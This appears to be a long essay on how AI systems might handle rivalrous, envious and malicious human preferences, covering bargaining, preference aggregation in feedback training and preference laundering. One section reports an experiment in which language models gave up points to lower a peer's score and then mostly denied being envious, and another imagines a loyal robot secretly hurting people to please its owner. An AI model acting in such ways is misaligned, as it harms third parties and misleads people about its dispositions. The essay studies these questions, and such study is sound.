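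Offering people money to give up something they hold sacred, such as holy land, also seems to make them less willing to compromise, according to research cited in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013). They seem more willing to give it up in exchange for something else they hold sacred. So an AI trying to settle a religious rivalry might do better to propose that each side recognize the other than to offer money.

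### Relative gains between states

Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether rivalry of this sort stops countries from cooperating. In 1988 Joseph Grieco maintained that a state will turn down a deal that would bring it large gains if it expects its partner to gain more. His reason was security. No world government protects states from one another, so each has to worry about falling behind in power. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, sets out the formula that Grieco proposed,

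U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures its sensitivity to the gap. This has the same form as the formula for Ana's concern about being ahead, with k in place of a, and it corresponds to a b of k/(1 + k).

Lieshout objects that Grieco's formula allows more cooperation than Grieco concludes. Suppose a state expects 25 units from a deal and its partner expects 60. With a k of 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, so it should sign, although its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout adds that Grieco neglects what would happen without the deal. A state that hates to see its ally gain more may still join the alliance if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Both criticisms seem right. A dislike of falling behind rules out some deals, but how many depends on k and on what would happen without a deal.

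Grieco's states want relative power for safety rather than for its own sake. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, built a simple model in which states' concern for relative gains comes from the constraints they face rather than their preferences. Suppose a trade deal would bring Denmark 3 units and Sweden 7. A Denmark that cared nothing for rank would still refuse if Sweden could spend its extra 4 units on an army and take everything. If Sweden would lose so much by fighting that it would never attack, Denmark would have no reason to refuse.

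An AI that could guarantee every country's borders would remove much of the concern that Grieco described, but it would not satisfy Danes who simply want Denmark to be ahead.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but argues that it matters much less when more states are involved. To see why, suppose each party values its own holdings minus the average of everyone else's (b = 1), and two of them make a deal that brings each 1 unit.

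| Number of parties | Each dealmaker's net gain | Each outsider's net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | none |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The deal is pointless when there are only two parties, but with eleven, the partner's gain barely changes the average, so each dealmaker keeps nearly the whole benefit and pulls ahead of the other nine. A state can even accept a deal that gives its partner several times as much as it gets itself. Those left out have a reason to make their own deals, because otherwise they will fall behind.

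In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal replied with another proof, which he said did not depend on those assumptions. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, raised a different objection. He argued that states compare percentage gains and that their number now grows because existing states break up, as the Soviet Union did. If both are true, concern for relative gains can still block cooperation under many conditions.

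Snidal's result is of little help to an AI that serves everyone. The two dealmakers do well partly because the outsiders do badly, and the gains and losses in the table add up to zero. A deal that brought 1 unit to every party would be worth 1 − b to each, whether there were two parties or eight billion. The number of people also makes no difference if Ana compares herself only with Ben, because they are then in the two-party case.

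### What the cruellest party can demand

A dispute in AI alignment shows how much harm a badly chosen disagreement point can do. The dispute concerns coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and had reflected further. Since people might still disagree, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* borrowed a bargaining procedure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had designed for a person unsure which moral theory is right. In this "parliamentary model", delegates negotiate as if a randomly chosen delegate would decide everything if talks failed. The model was attractive because it let a minority use its influence on what it cared about most. For example, a few people who felt strongly about animals could protect them if most others were indifferent.

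Thomas Cederborg identified the flaw in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). He imagined a few fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves to suffer as much as possible. If chance put one of them in charge, the AI would inflict that suffering. The other delegates will therefore agree to a great deal to remove the risk.

In Yudkowsky's version of the arithmetic, the fanatics are 1% of the population. Let an ordinary person's utility be 1 in Heaven, 0 if they get nothing and −100 in Hell. If talks fail, the expected utility is

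0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse for the others than getting nothing, so the fanatics can demand every resource in the universe in return for leaving them alone, and the others are better off agreeing. The threshold is a harm 99 times as large as the benefit when 1% of people are fanatics, but only four times as large in a group of five with one sadist.

The fanatics may not get all they can demand, since −0.01 is only the worst bargain the others would accept, and the Nash solution gives the others more. Suppose there are 99 ordinary people who all want the same thing and one fanatic who would be as pleased to own everything as to see the others in Hell, and that the benefit of resources is proportional to the amount. If the Nash product is taken over all 100 people, the ordinary people keep 98% of the resources when Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Their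 share falls as Hell gets worse, and at 9,900 times they keep nothing. When the threat is bad enough, they would even accept the certainty of a milder torment. Cederborg stresses that there is no obvious limit to the harm a clever AI could devise, so using the Nash solution doesn't save the proposal.

Yudkowsky agreed. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, he wrote that the objection was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

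Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention an alternative, which is to measure gains from each party's worst available outcome. With the numbers above, that would be worse than the random dictator. Measured from Hell, an ordinary person gains 100 by getting nothing and only 101 by getting Heaven, so the fanatic gets everything under the Nash solution once Hell is 99 times as bad as Heaven is good.

Replacing the random dictator with majority rule would take away the fanatics' leverage, but *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* points out that it would again let 51% of people do what they like to the other 49%. The same essay considers keeping the lottery but allowing delegates to vote only for Pareto improvements. It argues that among billions of people, anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make things worse for somebody, so the delegates would have no options. Rivalry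 makes this hard to deny, since one person who minds a neighbour's good fortune is enough to block any change that benefits the neighbour.

Alternatively, the AI could do nothing if talks fail. Fanatics could then threaten only what they could do by themselves, which is a large improvement. But everyone would bargain from what they already have, so the rich and the well armed would do best. Between pure rivals, whoever is ahead today would stay ahead, because the one behind has nothing to offer that would make the other agree to trade places.

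Cederborg's own remedy is for the AI to ignore a preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of counting it. This removes the fanatics' threat. It would also affect Ana's wish to be richer than Ben, because that wish is partly about Ben and he is unlikely to approve of counting it.

### What compromise can offer rivals

Tomasik makes the case for bargaining with an example of two movements racing to control a powerful AI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in them, even if that means losing most wild habitat. If each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and each is equally likely to win, the race has an expected value of 50 for each. But the welfarists could agree to remove only the animals that the ecologists care least about, such as many of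 the insects, and keep the large and majestic ones. Tomasik supposes that this compromise would be worth 60 to each side.

The stronger side still ends up with more under a compromise. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, Tomasik's version of the Nash solution would give them about 88 and the welfarists about 34, compared with 80 and 20 from fighting on. He accepts that such a compromise follows the rule that "might makes right" and sees no way around it.

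Forethought is hopeful about such trades on a very large scale. If one group wanted a pleasant, familiar utopia and another wanted as much happiness as possible in the universe, the first could have the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Some groups could even share the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might build a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

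These bargains work because the parties want different things. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but of different gods. Despite this similarity, each has more to gain from trading with Claudia, who cares about the environment, because nothing can count as worship of both gods at once. Rivals like Ana and Ben are an extreme case. They have so little to trade because they both want the same thing, to be first. Tomasik's 60–60 deal would be impossible for them, because whatever one gained the other would lose. He notes that when values exclude each other completely and nobody minds taking risks, the parties gain nothing by compromising instead of gambling on the outcome.

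Threats can also spoil the trades that are possible. In another of Forethought's examples, Alice doesn't want to hurt animals but threatens to mistreat them because Bob cares about them. Unlike Cederborg's fanatics, she only wants leverage. Whether or not Bob gives in, he is likely to end up worse off than if she had never existed. Forethought hopes that advanced AI could make contracts that nobody can break, but the same ability to make binding commitments would make threats more credible. Forethought is also unsure whether all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

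Many rivalrous wishes still leave room for a deal. People with a b well below 1 will accept a growing economy if its gains are spread evenly enough. Rivals who care about different contests can trade victories. Suppose Ana values the chess title at 9 and the tennis title at 1, and Ben values them the other way round. Tossing a coin for each title is worth 5 to each of them on average, but letting each win their favourite is worth 9. If one rival cares more about winning than the other, the one who cares less can accept a payment for conceding.

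Such payments may be easier to arrange while people still lack other things. Forethought observes that the same bargaining rule can give different results before and after people become very rich, because they satisfy their easily met wants first and then turn to wants that more resources never quite satisfy. A man who needs an operation might give up his claim to first place in exchange for it, but an AI has less to offer him once it has given everybody good health and a fine house.

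A wish for others to suffer is much harder to accommodate. Any deal that satisfies it needs a victim, and any deal that compensates the person for giving it up rewards them for having it. A wish to dominate permanently is nearly as difficult, because the losing side never gets a turn at winning. If two people want only to beat each other at the same contest, and want it equally strongly, a fair coin toss can at least decide the winner. But if the AI offered them both money, neither would be more willing to accept the result, since they care only about winning.

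## What current AI training does with rivalrous preferences

Companies that train language models show people two answers to a question and ask which is better. They do not ask whether Ana or Ben should be richer, so training combines many people's preferences but includes few rivalrous ones. Most rivalrous preferences come up later, when people use the model. For example, Ana might ask an assistant to help her beat Ben, while Ben asks another copy to help him beat her.

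### How comparisons change a model

A language model starts by learning to predict text, and developers then usually train it on human feedback. In the standard procedure, which Conitzer and colleagues describe, annotators see a prompt, such as "Explain how vaccines work", with two possible answers. They pick the one that better meets some criterion, such as helpfulness. Developers then fit a reward model, a second program that scores answers, so that its scores predict the annotators' choices. The usual formula is

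share preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

where rA and rB are the two scores. If the annotators are evenly divided, the scores are equal. If 55% prefer A, its score is about 0.2 higher.

Finally, developers adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Halpern and colleagues point out that a small gap in scores can have a large effect at this stage. In the idealised case, the adjustment multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by e^(β(rA − rB)), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the model used to give A and B equally often, and 55% of annotators preferred A. With a β of 10, the adjusted model would give A about 88% of the time.

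In a variant called constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and another model uses it to compare responses, but someone still has to decide who writes the list.

### Comparing answers, not fortunes

Annotators compare answers, and most answers don't affect who ranks above whom. Most rivalrous preferences are therefore absent from the judgments that training combines. Ana, an annotator, may want to be richer than Ben more than she wants anything else, but she can't express that by choosing between two explanations of vaccines.

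Political questions are an exception. Suppose the prompt asks whether Denmark or Sweden is the greater country, and annotators compare a pro-Swedish answer, a pro-Danish answer and a balanced one. Swedish partisans make up 55% of the annotators and Danish partisans 40%, and both groups rank their own side's answer first and the balanced answer second. The other 5% rank the balanced answer first and are evenly split over which of the other two is better. The table shows the percentage of annotators who prefer each answer to each of the others.

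| Answer | Over pro-Swedish | Over balanced | Over pro-Danish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Swedish | | 55 | 57.5 | 56.25 |
| Balanced | 45 | | 60 | 52.5 |
| Pro-Danish | 42.5 | 40 | | 41.25 |

With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the reward model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, shown in the last column, so the pro-Swedish answer wins. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring compromises that no group strongly objects to, but a compromise wins only if enough people like it. If the groups were 40%, 30% and 30%, the balanced answer would win easily.

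The result can also depend on how many versions of an answer the annotators see. If the pool contained five wordings of the pro-Danish answer instead of one, the balanced answer would overtake the pro-Swedish one, even though no one's preferences had changed. This is because the balanced answer beats the pro-Danish one by a wider margin than the pro-Swedish answer does, and each extra wording adds another comparison in which it has that advantage. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates.

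Rivalry can also enter training when users ask for help beating a particular person. Suppose a candidate for mayor asks for a speech that makes her opponent look weak. If annotators judge only how helpful each draft is to her, they may well prefer the more damaging one, and the opponent has no say. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers should ideally consider the preferences of everyone an AI system will affect. That would include the opponent, who would presumably prefer the less damaging draft.

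### What the theory lets people want

Conitzer and colleagues recommend an approach based on social choice theory, in which voters may rank the options for any reason, including envy. Rivalrous preferences can therefore count wherever an option affects somebody's standing. The researchers also consider letting a model choose its answer at random, with probabilities that depend on people's preferences, because always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair.

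Halpern and colleagues discuss a method of this kind, called a maximal lottery. It assigns probabilities to the answers so that no other lottery over them would win a majority against it on average. If the options were the three orders in which Ana, Ben and Carla could rank, where every order loses to another, it would give each order a one-in-three chance. This is an attractive way to break the tie, but it would not help the Danes, because the pro-Swedish answer beats both of the others and the lottery would always choose it.

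In the model that Halpern and colleagues use, each annotator has a number for every answer to every prompt. That number may reflect how the answer affects other people, but the model has no separate term for what others get, so a developer could not tell envy from any other reason for disliking an answer. The developer also cannot learn how strongly people feel from a single comparison per annotator. If annotators split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent or divided into two hostile camps. Under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to tell these cases apart.

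The framework of Wojtowicz and colleagues can represent rivalry explicitly. It describes each outcome by a list of features and gives each person a weight for every feature. If the features include Ana's money and Ben's money, an Ana who wants to be ahead could have a weight of 1 on her own money and −0.4 on Ben's. But none of the choices in their data was about the chooser's own rank. People chose which patient should get a kidney, which organisation should get donated food, whom a runaway vehicle should spare and which chatbot answer was better.

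Wojtowicz and colleagues compared ways of combining 2,387 annotators' preferences about chatbot answers. They counted an annotator as harmed if the model's choices were worse for that person, on average, than random choices. Standard feedback training and maximising the sum of utilities both harmed some annotators. Requiring that nobody's welfare fall below a set floor prevented this, but it lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more.

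If Ana and Ben are pure rivals, with Ben's weights the reverse of Ana's, he loses whatever she gains over random choice. Such a floor forbids harm to either, so neither can gain, and the AI must favour neither on average. It could toss a coin, or let each win half the time. The Nash solution gave the same even-handed result, and reaching it this way requires no estimate of how much each wants to win.

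Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, fitting a model to pooled feedback has the same average effect on everyone as picking a random annotator for each question and following that person's choice. This result leaves out the sharpening that a high β produces. Cederborg's fanatics got their leverage from a random dictator in bargaining, but there is no bargaining here, so a fanatic would only decide an occasional answer.

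A rival can get more than a fair share of influence by exaggerating. An annotator who slightly prefers the pro-Danish answer might choose it six times in ten when shown similar pairs. If she chose it every time, she would pull the model further towards Denmark. The proof shows that exaggerating increases the influence of any annotator unless their honest choices are already completely consistent.

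The framework also lets designers set "public spirit", which is how much personal loss people should accept for a social gain. At 0, nobody may end up worse off than in some reference situation, and at one half, a person may lose as much as society gains on average. The setting runs only from 0 to 1, so it cannot describe someone who would accept a loss to make others worse off. Such a wish could still enter through the weights on features.

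### A loyal assistant for each rival

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on others. It is socially aligned if it pursues the broader goals of society and takes into account everyone it affects. One of their examples is a recommendation system that is directly but not socially aligned. It keeps people on a social network, as its developer intended, but it also makes politics more polarised, and he leaves it running.

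Ordinary job applications raise the same problem. Suppose Ana and Ben, who are equally qualified, apply for a job that each values as much as 40 hours of free time. A plain application takes 2 hours and a polished one takes 10. If both send the same kind, each has a 50% chance. Without AI, an applicant who sends a polished application has only a 60% chance against one who sends a plain one. The extra 10 percentage points are worth 4 hours to the applicant, but polishing takes 8 more hours, so both send plain applications.

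If each of them now has an assistant that researches the employer, runs practice interviews and suggests improvements, ten hours' work produces a much better application. A polished application now has an 80% chance of getting the job against a plain one. The table shows the value of each applicant's chance of getting the job minus the hours spent, with Ana's result first.

| | Ben spends 2 hours | Ben spends 10 hours |
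|---|---|---|
| Ana spends 2 hours | 18, 18 | 6, 22 |
| Ana spends 10 hours | 22, 6 | 10, 10 |

Ana is better off spending ten hours than two, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. Each assistant therefore gives its user good advice by recommending the extra work. When both applicants follow that advice, each still has a 50% chance of success. Together they have lost 16 hours, even though both assistants are loyal to their users.

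As in Tyssedal's example of candidates competing for jobs, this can happen even if neither Ana nor Ben cares about rank, but caring about it makes them compete harder. If the pleasure of beating Ben made winning worth more than 80 hours to Ana, she would have polished her application even without AI.

If the extra work showed the employer which candidate was better, the firm might gain more than the applicants lost. But Ana and Ben are equally qualified, so their polished applications would mainly show that both had help.

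A socially aligned assistant would suggest that they both stop at two hours. But Ana could then switch to a more loyal assistant and raise her result from 18 to 22. Korinek and Balwit expect that social alignment will generally require outside intervention through social norms, laws, markets or the design of technology, because training one assistant differently doesn't remove a conflict between its user and other people.

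It is also unclear whether social alignment should count Ben's distress at seeing Ana hired. He is affected, but Korinek and Balwit would include effects on others only "to the extent that society views this as desirable". A society that regarded envy as Ben's own problem could exclude his distress, and philosophers disagree about whether such distress should count.

### Envy-like choices by language models

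The assistants themselves may behave as if they cared about rank. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested eight language models: GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen 3, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek-V3. In a game, each model chose one of four options that gave points to itself and to another model. It could change its choice after being told whether it was ahead or behind, and by a little or a lot, and again after being told what the other model had supposedly chosen. The researchers ran 896 such conversations for each of three sets of payoffs.

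In one set, option A gave the model 5 points and its peer 7, while option B gave the model 4 and its peer 2. The other two options also put the model two points ahead but gave it fewer points than B. A model maximizing only its own score would choose A. Claude and DeepSeek chose B on every turn, giving up one point to turn a two-point deficit into a two-point lead.

People might behave similarly in a contest. Under the average human weights that Fehr and Charness reported, someone dividing money would prefer A, but someone in a competitive game would find A and B about equally good. The instructions described the game as an evaluation alongside a peer, which may have encouraged the models to compete.

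In another set, the options gave the model and its peer 5 and 7 points, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, or −1 and −6. Llama moved from moderate choices to ones that greatly lowered its peer's score, even when it lost points itself. In a conversation from the first set, Qwen gave up four points to lower its peer's score after the peer made an aggressive move.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues conclude that Llama was highly envious and Mistral consistently cooperative, but the evidence for such labels is weaker than it looks. Mistral also reliably chose B in the first set of payoffs, yet they call its choices fair while suggesting that Claude's and DeepSeek's ethical explanations may have masked competition. One of their three scores is also confusing, because they describe it as measuring how much a model puts its own points first, but the formula gives 0 to a model that takes as many points as it can and 1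 to one that takes as few as it can.

The researchers also adapted questionnaires about human envy. The models rated eleven statements about being outperformed from 1 to 7, and their average ratings ranged from about 4.7 to 6.7. GPT-5-mini gave some of the highest ratings, and Gemini described being surpassed by a lesser model as "infuriating". Yet the models mostly denied being envious when asked directly. Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that a model may give answers that sound acceptable or report emotions it doesn't have.

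These results show how particular models responded to particular prompts, not what people value. The points were worth nothing, and the eight models behaved so differently from one another that they cannot all represent humanity accurately. On a workplace questionnaire, the pattern in the models' ratings of situations as a challenge was nearly the opposite of the human pattern, with an average correlation of −0.80. An AI that added up people's preferences should therefore not count Llama's choices as human preferences for rivalry.

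They could still matter to Ana. If she asked an assistant to earn as much as possible for her and it gave up some of her money to make Ben poorer, it would fail her by her own standards.

### Richer values or a fixed floor

Developers could also stop treating people's raw preferences as the target. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using "thick models of value", which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to other things the person values. The paper proposes these models for both AI systems and institutions such as companies and governments.

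They object that a preference ordering records what someone would choose but not why. Ana's wish to be richer than Ben looks the same whether she fears poverty, wants respect or enjoys beating him. Asking people to write down their values doesn't solve the problem, because a slogan such as "Family Values" may express a considered view or just loyalty to a political tribe. In one method they favour, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks the interviewees what they would pay attention to in such a choice, so that their answers go beyond "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

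One of their filters keeps only considerations that are themselves part of living well and drops those that merely help people get something else, such as "acquiring wealth." If Ana said she wanted to be richer than Ben, the interviewer would ask what that was for. She might answer that she wanted security and her colleagues' respect, and an AI could help both her and Ben get those.

But Ana might answer that being above Ben was part of living well, so this filter might not remove her wish. Edelman and colleagues discuss other filters that probably would. One keeps only considerations that look good from many people's standpoints. Another keeps only principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and Ben could reasonably reject one that put Ana above him.

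The main objection to those stricter filters is that using them means deciding that dominance has no place in a good life. Edelman and colleagues say they are not imposing any single vision of flourishing, and compare their approach to a grammar, which limits how people can express themselves but not what they say. But a grammar in which Ana cannot state her wish does limit what she can say. That limit may be justified, but it needs a moral defence. Another difficulty is practical: people may accept whatever values an interviewing model suggests. Edelman and colleagues raise this worry about other text-based methods, and they describe their own approach as "still mostly theoretical".

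Kazeev and Phan would let Ana keep her wish but would limit what an AI may do to fulfil it. Their minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness apply whatever the user wants, so the AI could write Ana a persuasive application but not invent a reference for her.

The floor matters most where unfair advantage is normal. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people often got jobs through personal connections. An assistant trained to follow local preferences might help Ana get her uncle to call the employer, but Kazeev and Phan's would not. They argue that favouring one's own group and assuming others' gains are one's own losses can be sensible in a corrupt society, but that these habits also keep it corrupt. An AI that supplied fluent arguments and scripts for these habits would make them harder to escape.

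A group that wanted to dominate another could not use such an AI for fraud, bribery or intimidation, but it could still use the AI to win an election and then pass laws that kept its rivals subordinate. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" to mean that rules apply predictably and to everyone, and they treat unjust laws as a separate problem. For example, a law that reserved high office for members of one faith could still be predictable.

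Critics may say that the floor is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but reply that each part depends on something other than public opinion, such as facts for accuracy and results for competence. This reply is good for accuracy but weaker for competence, because results have to serve some goal, and Kazeev and Phan let the user choose it. If Ana's goal is to beat Ben and Ben's is to beat Ana, they will still lose 16 hours even if both their assistants are accurate, honest, lawful and competent.

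## Leaving envy, malice and other preferences about other people out of the count

Suppose a developer gave no weight to Ben's distress at seeing Ana get ahead, or to similar preferences about other people. The AI would then have no reason to back Sweden against Denmark just because there are more Swedes, or to ruin a celebrity just because a thousand people resented her. This is an example of preference laundering, which means removing or correcting some preferences before adding up the rest. Its defenders give different reasons for it and disagree about what to remove.

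### Reasons to leave a preference out

John Harsanyi, whose theorem supplies the usual argument for adding utilities, wanted to leave some preferences out of the sum. He explained why in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He thought people's obligations to each other rest on general goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards Ana might oblige others to help her find a house, but no amount of it could oblige them to help her hurt Ben out of malice. Harsanyi therefore gave no weight to sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even in someone who was well informed and had reasoned carefully. He still considered a spiteful person part of the moral community and gave her other preferences full weight.

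The philosopher J. J. C. Smart took the opposite view. He imagined a universe whose only inhabitant is delighted by the false belief that other people exist and are in torment. Smart thought this universe better than one whose inhabitant held the same belief and grieved over it. In his view, sadistic pleasure is bad only because of what it usually leads to. But his example doesn't refute Harsanyi's argument, because it includes no one else for the sadist to hurt, and Harsanyi was asking whether anyone has to help a sadist hurt a third person.

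Sadism is also the main example in *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010; first published in 1986). A moral theory based only on amounts of utility cannot distinguish between what a starving man gains from food and what he gains from indulging his sadism. One solution is to count every preference and then use rights to block the worst results. Goodin prefers to filter the preferences before counting them. Suppose that Ana hates Ben and an AI is choosing between two routes for a noisy road. Ben's rights would stop the AI from torturing him to please her. But he has no right to a quiet street, so her hatred could still tip the decision towards the route past his house unless the AI filtered it out first.

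The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader filter in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets or does, from external preferences, about what others get or do. Suppose a town can build a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty people want to swim, fifty want to see plays, and another twenty would use neither but admire swimmers. The pool wins by 60 to 50 if everyone votes, but the theatre wins by 50 to 40 if only personal preferences count. Dworkin called the first result a form of double counting, because each swimmer benefits from his own preference and again from those of his admirers.

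H. L. A. Hart objected in 1979 that nobody is counted twice, because each admirer is a separate person with one vote. Ignoring that vote means not counting the admirer at all. Hart was right about the arithmetic, but Dworkin also had a deeper reason for leaving such preferences out. He thought a procedure meant to treat people as equals should not give them less because others think less of them. If the twenty had voted for the pool out of contempt for theatregoers, the totals would have been the same, but the theatregoers would have lost their theatre because others despised them.

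Some preferences fall on both sides of Dworkin's line. A student's wish to attend a law school with no black classmates is about his own surroundings, but he has it only because of his contempt for other people. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) treats personal preferences based on external ones as a separate category. Ana's wish to be richer than Ben is also hard to place, since it is about her own position but refers to what he has.

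The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued for a different rule in 1999, under which society would add up people's happiness instead of their preferences. If Ana is delighted when her brother does well, her delight counts as part of her own happiness. She may also want him to do well for his own sake, even if that makes her less happy. Ng called this further concern non-affective, and would leave it out because the brother's happiness is already in the sum. The same rule applies to malice, so any pleasure Ana takes in her brother's failure counts, but her wish for him to fail does not.

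In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi extends his earlier filter to exclude all external preferences, meaning preferences about other people, from the sum that society should maximise. He accepts that people really do want things for others, and not just for the pleasure it gives them. Parents make sacrifices for their children's happiness, and fans enjoy their team's victory because they already wanted the team to win. But on his view, a fan's wish for victory can be genuine without giving others a reason to bring it about.

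### Russell's caring factors

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) applies Harsanyi's idea to AI. He imagines a robot loyal only to its owner, Harriet. If Harriet enjoyed other people's suffering, the robot would look for legal or undetectable ways to hurt them, and would tell her about it afterwards so that she could enjoy it. Russell doubts that laws could stop this, because a capable machine would keep finding loopholes. He concludes that the robot must consider other people's preferences as well as its owner's.

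His model divides each person's utility into two parts. WA is Ana's own well-being, meaning things like shelter, warmth and safety, and WB is Ben's. Each person also has a caring factor, CA for Ana and CB for Ben, which measures how much they care about the other's well-being.

UA = WA + CA × WB

UB = WB + CB × WA

An AI that maximises the sum of the two utilities therefore maximises

(1 + CB) × WA + (1 + CA) × WB

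The weight on Ben's well-being depends on how Ana feels about him. If she is indifferent to him, CA is 0 and the weight is 1. If she is fond of him, the weight is more than 1. If CA is −0.5, the weight falls to 0.5. If three people each felt that way about him, the weight would be 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the AI could then increase the total by harming him.

Russell calls negative caring factors "negative altruism". He agrees with Harsanyi that sadism should be ignored, and says designers may reasonably put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice". In the model, this means replacing a negative factor with zero, which restores Ben's weight to 1.

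He leaves positive factors unchanged, although they make the AI favour selfish people over kind ones. Suppose a single cake would add 5 to Ana's well-being or 3 to Ben's. Ana cares about Ben as much as about herself, so CA is 1, and Ben cares only about himself.

| Who gets the cake | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The AI gives the cake to Ben, who would enjoy it less. Russell acknowledges that the kinder person may end up with less, but says that in his simple model this person would be at peace with the outcome and would resist any transfer back. But Ana would rather have the cake herself, since her utility is 5 if she gets it and 3 if Ben does. She has already taken his enjoyment fully into account, and the AI then counts it again. If Ana's concern for Ben is non-affective, Ng's method leaves it out and gives her the cake.

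Russell thinks negative altruism is more common than one might expect, though he attributes it mostly to envy and pride rather than sadism. He retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a Bangladeshi farmer after a flood. The farmer had lost his house, his fields and a child, but said he was happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. One farmer is weak evidence about how common such feelings are, but the experiments in which people paid to burn others' money suggest that other people have them too.

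Mathematically, envy and pride work much like sadism. If Ana gets p units of utility for every unit by which her well-being exceeds Ben's, her utility is

WA + p(WA − WB) = (1 + p)WA − pWB

The last term has a minus sign, just as it would if she were a sadist. The AI has to remove the whole comparison, not only that term. If it set only that term to zero, Ana's utility would be 2WA when p is 1, and the AI would give her well-being twice the weight of Ben's because of her pride.

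In his talk slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) groups pride and envy with sadism and proposes to "zero out" all three. In his book, he more hesitantly raises the possibility of giving pride and envy little or no weight, but warns that they are so widespread that designers should first think carefully about the consequences. For example, pride and envy may be essential to people's self-esteem.

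Envious and malicious preferences may also be hard to isolate. Suppose that each unit of Ben's well-being pleases Ana by 0.5 because she is fond of him and pains her by 0.3 because she envies him. The net effect is 0.2, so she will treat him exactly as Carla does if Carla feels no envy and each unit of his well-being pleases her by 0.2. An AI that removed envy should use 0.5 for Ana and 0.2 for Carla, but it couldn't tell from their choices which of them was envious.

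### Asking what is good for people, or what should happen

Whether to count a preference about other people also depends on what the AI is trying to find out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own welfare, from all-things-considered preferences, which concern what is best overall, including moral and social considerations. Both can differ from the preferences that developers collect.

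Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of asking users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that could write copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. Counting these answers equally is reasonable if the aim is to maximise users' immediate welfare. But the answers are an incomplete guide to what the model should do, all things considered, because nobody asked users about the law or the rights of writers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might then have a veto. In other cases, developers could give more weight to the people most at risk of harm, who often know more about that harm.

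The distinction also affects how an AI should treat rivalry. Ana might say she wants to be richer than Ben when asked what would be best for her, but say that the AI should treat them both fairly when asked what it should do. Her second answer would contain no rivalry to filter out. A nationalist, though, might sincerely answer the second question by saying that Denmark ought to dominate Sweden. That is an opinion about what should happen, which can be mistaken. Overruling a mistaken opinion doesn't harm the person who holds it in the way that leaving him hungry would, so there is less reason to add it to the sum of people's interests.

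Restricting the count to welfare preferences might not remove rivalry, because rank may be part of welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theories hold that if people care about how they compare with others, the comparison is part of their welfare. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have argued that excelling at something can make a life better and that excellence is essentially comparative. A violinist who wants to be outstanding cannot get her wish if everyone else plays as well as she does.

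### Four wishes

The table shows how the filters differ by listing what each would count when someone wants to earn more than their brother, wants a rival nation to be humbled, wants less inequality, or wants their child to succeed.

| Wish | Drop antisocial preferences | Drop external preferences | Count only happiness | Drop negative caring factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To earn more than one's brother | All of it, unless it is envy | The income only | Pleasure or pain at the comparison | The income only |
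| To see a rival nation humbled | Nothing | Nothing | Pleasure or pain at the result | Nothing |
| To reduce inequality | All of it | Nothing | Pleasure or pain at the result | Concern for the poor only |
| To see one's child succeed | All of it | Nothing | The parent's own joy or grief | All of it |

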